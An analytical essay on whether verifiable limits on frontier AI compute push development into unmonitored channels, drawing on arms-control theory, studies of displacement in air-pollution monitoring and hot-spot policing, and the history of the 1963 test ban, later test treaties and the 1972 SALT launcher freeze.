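# Do verifiable limits push AI development into channels nobody monitors?

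## How a limit can move activity instead of reducing it

Most proposals to restrain AI development limit things an outsider can check. They cap the computing used to train a model, control who may buy the chips, or require tests before a public release. Arms control has long worked in much the same way. Parties to an agreement want verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it, and states seldom accept limits that nobody can verify. Limits therefore tend to cover what is easy to see, which raises the worry that the people under them may carry on the same work somewhere else. This is called displacement, when a limit moves an activity to another place, method or actor instead of ending it.

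A limit can make the world safer even if it pushes some activity out of sight. But displacing even a small amount of activity can make the world more dangerous if that activity is the most dangerous kind. Telling which has happened requires knowing what developers do, how much of it outsiders can see, and what developers would have done without the limit.

### The stages of a model and what shows from outside

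A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its developer starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. Both the work those chips do and their capacity to do it are called compute. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They often measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, on smaller sets of examples or on tasks with a reward for success, until it answers questions and carries out work usefully.

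Inference is the running of a trained model. Developers can get better results from the same model by letting it compute longer on each task, which is called inference-time scaling, so inference is now a source of capability as well as a way of selling it. The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, either before its release or instead of it. Some of this internal use may be capabilities research, which aims to make future models more able rather than safer. To release a model, the developer sells access over the internet or publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that anyone with suitable chips needs in order to run it.

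Pretraining is the most visible of these activities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event", since it needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the chip supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced chips. Monitors can't count data and algorithms the way they can count chips, because anyone can copy them.

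Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. To find that out, a monitor needs the operator's logs, inspectors, or hardware that reports on its own use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power consumption alone would distinguish a forbidden training run from other work if a state were trying to disguise it. They also doubt that monitors could reliably find secret data centres, and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. Monitors could also use the fact that chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips that only generate text. In principle, they could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but throttle the group's link to the outside. The group could still generate text, but using it in a larger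 training run would be very inefficient.

The later stages are harder to watch. Further training can use fewer chips, and from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre. Monitoring inference, as Scher and Thiergart point out, means knowing where every running copy of the model is. Internal use leaves almost no outward trace. No customer uses the model and no one outside can test it, so outsiders depend on what the developer discloses or an employee reveals. Anyone can test a released model, but by then the work is done. Daley makes the same point about training, arguing that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but does not give warning.

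### Why agreements leave so much out

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because the access that proves compliance also exposes other secrets. They think the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could always dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they wished.

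Their model has two states. A monitors, and B may secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices it with probability τ. A deal holds without any inspectors when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value that the deal saves and its collapse would destroy, G is what B gains from being newly armed compared with what it would get under punishment, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is what B stands to lose. B's attempt to arm comes to light if it succeeds, with probability λ, or if it fails and A detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ). The right side is B's temptation to arm. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so for any given temptation there is a minimum quality of monitoring that the deal needs. If A can reach that minimum with spies or national technical means (a state's own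 remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismometers), the two can sign without B admitting inspectors.

If A cannot verify B's compliance from outside, B has to admit inspectors. Inspectors raise B's openness, τ, but they also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Past a certain level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if the minimum openness needed for verification exceeds that level.

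In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited battleships without providing for inspection, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, because conscripts could be mobilised and civilian aircraft factories converted quickly. Inspection might have made an agreement possible, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. Inspection conflicted with security even more sharply in Iraq in the 1990s, where the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though, as investigators later established, it had suspended the programmes by 1996.

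Negotiators can sometimes soften the conflict. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the permitted ones. Still, the deals in Coe and Vaynman's cases tend to be narrow and to cover things that are easy to monitor. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade while other arming continued. This looks like displacement, but it does not show that money moved from battleships to aircraft, or that the powers would have built fewer aircraft without the treaties.

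How severe the conflict is depends partly on the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, reduce the technology's part to two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forbidden military activity from permitted civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, how developers build and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector would see beyond the activity being checked. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies into the four combinations of high and low distinguishability and integration, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

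| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Two cases, among them long-range missiles from about 1970 | Inspectors would see too much, so states rely on intelligence or restrict inspections. Sixteen cases, among them warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements need intrusive inspections, but states can often tolerate them. Six cases, among them nuclear material | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements. Five cases, among them cyber weapons and drones |

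Space technology went from the most favorable conditions for arms control to the least favorable. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon in orbit. By the 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

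Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges" for the same reasons: the military purpose of a system is hidden in its code, and AI is spreading into everything. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, though states could then respond only after the damage. Their view of AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, and they left out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors. More importantly, their prediction concerns agreements about military uses. To verify a limit on the size of training runs, an inspector would have to establish how much computing took place, which is a more physical matter than what the model is for. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve a commercial product,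 an intelligence agency and a weapons programme, so an inspector would still see a great deal.

Limits on compute therefore ease only half of the problem, and they have a drawback of their own. People fear dangerous capabilities, but the limits apply to the amount of computation, so they don't cover anything that produces capability without adding to the measured total.

### Where the activity goes

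A developer or state under a limit can carry on in several ways. One is a hidden violation, which means secretly doing what the agreement forbids. The classic example is an undeclared facility, a site that its owner was required to report but did not. In AI, this could be a secret cluster of chips. Another is legal substitution, which means switching to something that serves the same end but that the agreement does not limit. For example, if a rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, called a compute threshold, a developer can stay below the threshold and use the compute it saves for inference-time scaling without breaking the rule.

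Activity can also move to another jurisdiction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity abroad, which lets them avoid checks based on where chips are or where sellers shipped them. Whether this violates a limit depends on the wording. A government that promised not to train large models breaks its promise even if the chips are abroad, but a company bound only by its own country's law may be acting legally. Activity can also move to another developer. If a limit slows one company, a rival outside the limit may take over its customers, staff and chips.

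Daley instead distinguishes cases by why monitoring fails. A clandestine cluster is a detection problem because nobody sees it. A training run spread across several firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution, because every piece may be visible without anyone adding the pieces together or knowing whose they are. This second problem matters because a developer can train one model on chips at several sites that exchange updates over a network (distributed training). More efficient algorithms create a third problem. The monitor sees everything and counts it correctly, but the total no longer tracks capability, because a permitted run now yields a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

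Hidden clusters and better algorithms need different remedies. Better satellites may find a hidden cluster, and a lower threshold compensates for better algorithms for a while, but neither solves the other problem. Researchers improve algorithms whether or not a limit exists, since efficiency saves money, so only the improvement that the limit provoked counts as displacement. The rest makes the limit outdated, which is a real defect but needs a different fix.

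### How much displacement is too much

Let R be the amount of activity that a limit cuts in the channel it covers, and let D be the amount that reappears elsewhere because of the limit. The displacement rate is D/R, which is zero if none of the cut activity moved and one if all of it did.

Units of activity are not equally dangerous everywhere. Write r_old for the risk per unit in the limited channel and r_new for the risk per unit in the channel where the activity ends up. Then

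change in risk = D × r_new − R × r_old

and risk falls only if

D/R < r_old / r_new

Suppose a limit cuts 60 units of activity, 20 of them reappear elsewhere, and each of those is twice as risky as before. The displacement rate is one third, below the break-even rate of one half, so risk falls. The limit removes 60 original units' worth of risk and the displaced activity adds back 40, for a net reduction of 20. Small changes in these assumptions would reverse the result.

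| Units cut | Units reappearing | Risk per unit, compared with before | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 2 times | −20 |
| 60 | 30 | 2 times | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 times | +20 |
| 60 | 20 | 3 times | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 times | +20 |
| 60 | 60 | half | −30 |

The last row is easy to forget. Even if every unit moves, a limit does good when the activity lands somewhere safer.

Moving AI development out of sight could raise or lower the risk per unit of activity. A hidden project has no outside testers, may have worse security, and gives other states no chance to respond. It is also likely to be slower and more expensive, with fewer chips and people, so each unit of compute yields less capability. Comparing the risk per unit of hidden and visible AI development is a matter of judgement rather than measurement. People who disagree about whether limits backfire often disagree about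 this comparison more than about how much activity would move.

The arithmetic adds up risk unit by unit, but a single hidden project that reaches a dangerous capability could pose more risk than a hundred small ones that do not. It also needs a common unit, and a FLOP of training does not contribute to capability in the same way as a FLOP of inference. When a developer moves from training to inference, the comparison has to be based on what the resulting systems can do.

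The harder requirement is the counterfactual. Both R and D compare what happens with the limit to what would have happened over the same period without it. Suppose that, in the same example, activity outside the limit rose from 10 units to 40 after the limit came in, but would have grown to 20 anyway. The limit then caused only 20 of the 30 extra units, and it did some good. Attributing all 30 to the limit, at twice the risk, would make the harm appear to cancel the benefit exactly. Displacement can also be underestimated, because activity outside may stay flat when it would otherwise have fallen. And if the limited channel was going to shrink anyway, R is smaller than the visible drop. The counterfactual matters a lot in AI because nearly everything is growing. Developers have commercial reasons to scale up inference and connect distant data centres whether or not any rule restricts their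 training runs.

### Displacement in air pollution and policing

Economists and criminologists have directly measured whether limits move activity instead of reducing it, using comparisons that AI policy mostly lacks. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) examines air-quality monitoring in the United States. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency let many monitoring sites sample airborne particles on only one day in six, and it published the calendar in advance. Counties that exceed the national standard face heavy costs, so they had a reason to keep their air cleaner on sampling days. To cover the other days as well, Zou used satellite measurements of particles around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

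Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the annual standard, and it disappeared when they had been far below. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day. Sites that sampled one day in three showed a gap of under 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did detect a response at those far from an everyday monitor. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since cities were about 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days.

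Polluters cut back on monitored days but shifted little of that pollution to unmonitored ones. Zou examined 490 cases in which a monitoring site that took readings every sixth day closed, comparing each with sites in the same state that stayed open. After a closure, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. The limit therefore achieved a small real reduction on one day in six, but the official record understated pollution because it came from the cleanest days.

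The people responsible for a monitoring instrument sometimes interfere with it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether air monitors stopped sampling when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

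Policing researchers look for displacement in space. "Hot-spot" policing concentrates officers on the few streets or addresses where crime is most frequent, and critics have long objected that criminals will move to nearby streets. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. All the studies had comparison areas under ordinary policing, and 27 were randomised. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, though the average effect was small. Where researchers also looked at the surrounding streets, crime there fell (a negative D, in the terms above) more often than it rose.

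In some cases, policing a small area does move crime elsewhere. In Philadelphia, foot patrols in 60 violent spots cut street violence by 23% over twelve weeks, and some of it moved nearby, but less than the patrols had prevented. The results from Bogotá are more troubling. In 2016 the city doubled police patrols and stepped up municipal services on high-crime streets. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomised the programme across 1,919 streets for eight months and found only modest direct effects, with most of the crime apparently moving to neighbouring streets. Braga and colleagues report that, under intensive patrols, property crime rose elsewhere by more than it fell on the patrolled streets. Violent crime may not have moved, and a summary by J-PAL, a network of development economists, mentions some indication that it fell overall (*Improving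 Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*). If so, the total harm from crime could have fallen even if the number of crimes did not.

*Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* describes a similar experiment in Medellín, also in Colombia, where police added patrols on 384 of 967 street segments for six months. Unlike the Bogotá study, it found no displacement, and car thefts fell in nearby hot spots too.

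The reassuring average deserves some discount when applied to AI, because researchers can find displacement only where they look for it. More than twenty of the studies in the policing review did not measure it at all, and many of the others looked only within a block or two. The Bogotá study covered distances up to 500 metres, but a developer that moves its computing to another country goes much further. Motive matters as well. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move while crimes of passion do not, and the motive of a developer with billions of dollars at stake is closer to the first kind. But moving is harder for a developer than for a thief, who can change streets in five minutes, because relocating a large training run requires finding thousands of chips and the power to run them.

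## Two nuclear limits drawn around what could be seen: the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile freeze

Nuclear arms negotiators have twice limited only the tests or weapons that the other side could readily observe. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground, where an explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. In May 1972 the two superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, but did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see. Underground tests and warheads both multiplied afterwards. The ban did push much of the Soviet testing underground, but the freeze probably did not cause most of the growth in warheads, because the programmes behind that growth predated it.

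### Three inspections or seven

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear explosions that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off in the open air between 1953 and 1958. One American test in the Pacific in 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protest spread around the world. In 1958 the three governments suspended testing and opened talks on a permanent ban on all nuclear tests.

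Underground tests were hard to verify. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* (1961), the physicist Fisk told President Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the existing American system would probably detect a Soviet underground explosion above 5 to 10 kilotons but could not identify it as an explosion. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors each year.

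For a while the Americans asked for twenty visits, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had mentioned two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten, which was already a concession. By April 1963 the American figure was seven. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, and as Daley points out, neither got its number from seismology.

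Khrushchev's reluctance illustrates the conflict between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place.

Part of the disagreement came from a mistake. After underground tests in 1958, American officials announced that small explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that more inspections would be necessary. Soviet negotiators disputed the figures, and they were right. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, but its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

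The difference between three and seven inspections a year was a real obstacle in 1963, but not the only one. Better seismology soon closed that gap in theory. The official history of the talks by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) records the agency's July 1965 estimate that three inspections a year would catch as much as seven would have in 1963. By then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of two or three and maintained that no inspections were needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were no keener on inspections. They argued that a few would make little difference, because nobody would ask to inspect the site of a test that nobody had noticed.

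Some Americans also wanted to keep underground testing for its own sake. In 1958 Edward Teller, who directed one of the two main weapons laboratories, sought a partial ban that would allow it, and early in 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning only atmospheric tests until the verification problem was solved. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that any permitted testing could give new nuclear powers a loophole. The limit that the negotiators eventually set matched what could be monitored, but it also suited people who wanted to keep testing.

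In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) gave a more principled reason for an exemption. If both countries banned all tests but could not detect the small ones, they argued, the Soviet Union would keep testing in secret while the United States obeyed. They opposed any treaty that did not let the United States test legally below the threshold of detection. Exempting underground tests met much of this objection, because both countries could then legally move their testing underground, whereas under a full ban only a cheater would have gained from hidden tests.

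### Displacement agreed in advance

The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. It allows underground explosions unless their debris crosses a border. The treaty provides no inspectors. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, each party relies on its own national technical means.

The Senate still had to approve the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have blocked it. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* made their support conditional on four "safeguards". The first was a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons. The others were well-staffed weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the air at short notice, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union and China. Kennedy (1963),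 in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

People who set limits usually either fail to foresee displacement or hope to avoid it, but the American government promised it in writing and might not have had a treaty otherwise. It is therefore odd to say that weapons developers evaded the test ban. The first part of the bargain also cannot be judged alone, because the choice in 1963 was between a ban with vigorous underground testing and, quite possibly, no ban.

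The Chiefs thought some testing could not move underground. They expected that the United States would be unable to catch up with the Soviet Union in the largest bombs, and that both countries would lose the chance to study some effects of nuclear explosions or to try out finished weapons under realistic conditions. But they thought the Soviet Union could catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. The treaty therefore held back weapons development, but mostly in the largest weapons, where the Chiefs believed the United States already had enough.

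### Where the tests went

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists the known explosions by year. The table divides them at the end of 1963. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests and the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| Country | In the air, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | In the air, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
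| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The three original parties stopped testing in the air completely and went on to conduct 1,199 tests underground. The treaty did not displace all of these. The United States conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, before the treaty, and averaged 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. It would surely have conducted many of those anyway. The Soviet record is much better evidence of displacement. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty, but averaged about 16 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1970.

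Even for the Soviet Union, the displacement rate depends heavily on what would have happened without a treaty. The years just before it are a poor guide, because a moratorium stopped nearly all testing from late 1958 to September 1961, and both superpowers then rushed to make up for lost time. If Soviet tests in the air would have continued at the 1957–58 average of 25 a year, roughly 60% of them moved underground. If they would have continued at the 1961–62 average of 68 a year, less than a quarter did. Neither rate is very plausible for a whole decade, and both estimates assume that the Soviet Union would not have tested underground without the treaty. A substantial share of the tests did move underground, but a substantial share probably did not.

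France and China refused to sign the treaty and set off 69 explosions in the air after 1963, China's last in 1980. These tests were gaps in the treaty's coverage rather than displacement, since it never bound either country and nobody moved a test to their territory to avoid it. Kennedy had hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China to give up its bomb, but it did not. The damage from the gap was limited, however. According to *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, a table from the Atomic Archive website, all the French and Chinese explosions in the air had a combined force of about 32 megatons, compared with 247 for the Soviet ones alone.

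### One harm fell and the other did not

The tests spread radioactive material and helped countries build better nuclear weapons. Moving a test underground affects these two harms very differently, so a single figure for the risk per test would be misleading.

The drop in fallout was a large gain. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government study from 2001, which found that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. According to the United Nations, an underground explosion that stays sealed releases almost nothing by comparison. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes leaks from both American and Soviet underground tests that drifted across international borders, and so may have broken the treaty. Officials from the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to embarrass each other about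 the leaks in public. Still, the fallout risk per test fell so far that, for this harm, the number of tests moved underground hardly matters.

The test ban did much worse at limiting weapons development. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited underground tests with making two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, far more effective against defended targets than they could otherwise have been. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* quotes him as evidence that underground testing had proved more valuable than people had known in 1963. Walske was defending his own programme and may have exaggerated. But the State Department, which had less reason to exaggerate, also concluded that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science &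 History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016).

The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the museum also quotes, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, but he thinks it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive. This is plausible, since a cost the United States could easily absorb might have discouraged a poorer country. But it is hard to verify, because countries had many other reasons not to build a bomb.

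A harsher view is that the treaty did harm by reassuring people. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the test ban the outstanding example. This criticism has some merit, because fallout was the harm that ordinary people could understand and fear, and once it had mostly gone, governments were under less pressure to end testing altogether. The superpowers did not agree on another limit on testing until 1974. But the treaty could have delayed a complete ban only if one had been within reach. The negotiations of 1965 suggest that it was not, since better seismology did not change the position of either the Soviet government or the Joint Chiefs.

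### Monitoring catches up

Underground tests did not remain hidden. Both sides had strong reasons to watch them, and the Joint Chiefs had made better monitoring one of their conditions. By 1965 the Americans had large seismic arrays, which combine readings from many widely spaced instruments. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed using them to police a ban on all underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.5, without inspections. It estimated that only about nine events a year above that size would remain unidentified. The Joint Chiefs objected that small tests would allow the Soviet Union to catch up, and the State Department objected that they would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. The proposal was not adopted, but by 1973 a resolution before the U.S. Senate cited "significant progress" in telling underground tests from earthquakes.

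In 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap was high, but both countries had been testing above it. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, counts at least 24 such Soviet tests and 13 American ones between 1972 and 1976.

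A threshold is harder to monitor than a complete ban in one respect, because a monitor has to measure each explosion as well as detect it. The strength of a tremor depends on the surrounding rock as well as on the force of the explosion, and neither side could measure the other's tests precisely. The negotiators therefore agreed to exchange geological data and the results of past tests. They also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations.

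Neither government ratified the treaty until 1990, so the data exchange did not happen, although both promised to respect the limit from 1976. American officials soon leaked charges that the Soviet Union was cheating. British seismologists thought the Americans were overestimating the size of Soviet explosions, because the hard rock at the Soviet site carried seismic waves differently from the softer rock in Nevada. Years later the experts accepted that the British figures were more accurate. Ifft says he still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. Because the limit could not be verified, it produced more suspicion than either side's behaviour may have deserved.

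The remedy was on-site access, which Khrushchev had found intolerable. In 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the force of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Both governments were satisfied, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. Testing was nearly over by then, so the Soviet Union monitored only two American tests under the new rules, and the United States never had the chance to monitor a Soviet one.

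The same negotiators also closed an obvious loophole. The Soviet Union carried out 124 nuclear explosions for engineering purposes, including excavation and putting out oil-well fires, and either country could have disguised a large weapons test as one of these. No instrument could reveal what an explosion was for, so the negotiators classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site would count as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere would count as peaceful. The same 150-kiloton cap applied to each individual explosion of either kind. The negotiators therefore avoided having to distinguish military from civilian activity, the problem that Vaynman and Volpe expect to defeat limits on AI, but this worked only because the same cap was acceptable for both uses.

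In 1996 most of the world's governments agreed to ban all nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories, but it is not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, which the signatories set up to monitor the treaty, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive gases. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) puts the network at more than 90% complete. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

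North Korea's test in September 2017 shows how much had changed since Fisk's letter. Seismic stations recorded it around the world, and Fedchenko reports that the CTBTO narrowed its location to 109 square kilometres, about a tenth of the area the treaty would allow inspectors to search. The network was less good at establishing what had exploded. Estimates of the force ranged from 50 kilotons to a megaton. Seismic waves can show that there was a large explosion but not that it was nuclear, and the organisation could not link any radioactive gas to the test unambiguously.

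### Muffled explosions and recent accusations

A country might still try to hide a test by muffling it. If a bomb explodes inside a large enough underground cavity, less of its energy passes into the surrounding rock, and distant instruments record a weaker tremor. Daley notes that the effect is real but its practical importance depends on uncertain assumptions. The tester has to find suitable rock, build the cavity and contain the debris without anyone noticing, and trust that the muffling will work. Weapons scientists already disagreed about this in 1958, when Teller argued that muffling would work and Carson Mark, of the other main American weapons laboratory, argued against him. Opponents of a ban have tended to assume that everything goes right for the cheat, while supporters have emphasised how much could go wrong and the consequences of being caught.

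American officials have several times accused other countries of secret testing. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete ban. When a reporter asked whether Russia was conducting nuclear tests, he said only that it was set up to be able to. Russia denied the charge. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, and the next day he said that Russia and China were testing "but they don't talk about it". The White House offered no evidence.

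In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made a more specific accusation. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used muffling to hide such tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The organisation later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors that day, too weak for it to determine the cause. China denied having tested. The problem is much the same as in 1963, though the tremors are far smaller. Their cause is unclear, and nobody has the right to inspect the site because the CTBT's provisions for on-site inspection apply only once it is in force.

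The value of a small hidden test depends on who conducts it. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, argues in a paper that the very smallest tests would give an established nuclear power little of value. That seems right, but the US National Academy of Sciences, in a 2002 assessment reproduced in the same paper, found that a country could conceal somewhat larger explosions, up to a kiloton or two, in some circumstances. An experienced nuclear power could use those to partly develop a thermonuclear weapon, while a country with little experience would learn much less. So monitoring has greatly reduced what countries can test in secret, and what remains is most useful to those that already have the most advanced weapons.

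### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Poseidon and Minuteman III, the missiles whose effectiveness Walske credited to underground testing, were the first American missiles to carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. Such missiles, known as MIRVs after their "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles", let both superpowers expand their arsenals under the first agreement that limited their long-range missiles.

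That agreement was part of SALT I, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in May 1972, and it ran for five years. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including those under construction. The agreement also allowed the Soviet Union more submarine tubes than the United States. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

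The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to dig and stays in place, and missile submarines come out of a few large shipyards. Satellites could not count warheads, which sit under a missile's nose cone inside a closed silo. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own launchers from them, and neither would accept more verification than that.

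Each government had proposed a limit on MIRVs, but neither accepted the other's offer. In 1970 the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, which would have left the Soviet Union free to test and so catch up with an American technology it did not yet have. As in 1963, the agreement left out what seemed to require inspectors. But a ban on flight tests alone would have needed no inspectors, because each side could track the other's missile tests from a distance. The United States had been flight-testing MIRVs since 1968 and did not want to give up its lead.

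Rounded American estimates of the warheads and bombs on long-range missiles and bombers show what happened next.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |

The United States began putting more warheads on each missile before the 1972 freeze, which is evidence against displacement in the American case, even though both governments added warheads after accepting a limit on launchers. The Air Force began to deploy Minuteman III in June 1970, and the Navy sent Poseidon to sea in March 1971, more than a year before the freeze. American warheads had already increased by about 1,700 by the time Nixon signed.

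The United States had also set the size of its programme before the agreement. The Pentagon planned to put Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 550 silos, and Poseidon, with about ten, in the 496 tubes of 31 submarines. These missiles would carry roughly 6,600 warheads and replace about 1,050 single-target missiles, a net gain of about 5,500 warheads. The actual increase between 1970 and 1979 was 5,200. Changes in the bomber force complicate the comparison, but the plans made before the freeze are enough to account for the whole American increase.

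The freeze also cut hardly any American activity that could have moved into areas the agreement did not limit. The number of American land-based launchers had not changed since 1967, and the Pentagon had no plans to build more. The Pentagon had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and the two countries agreed to restrict those defences on the same day that they froze their launchers. This made the main argument for MIRVs much weaker, but the programme continued.

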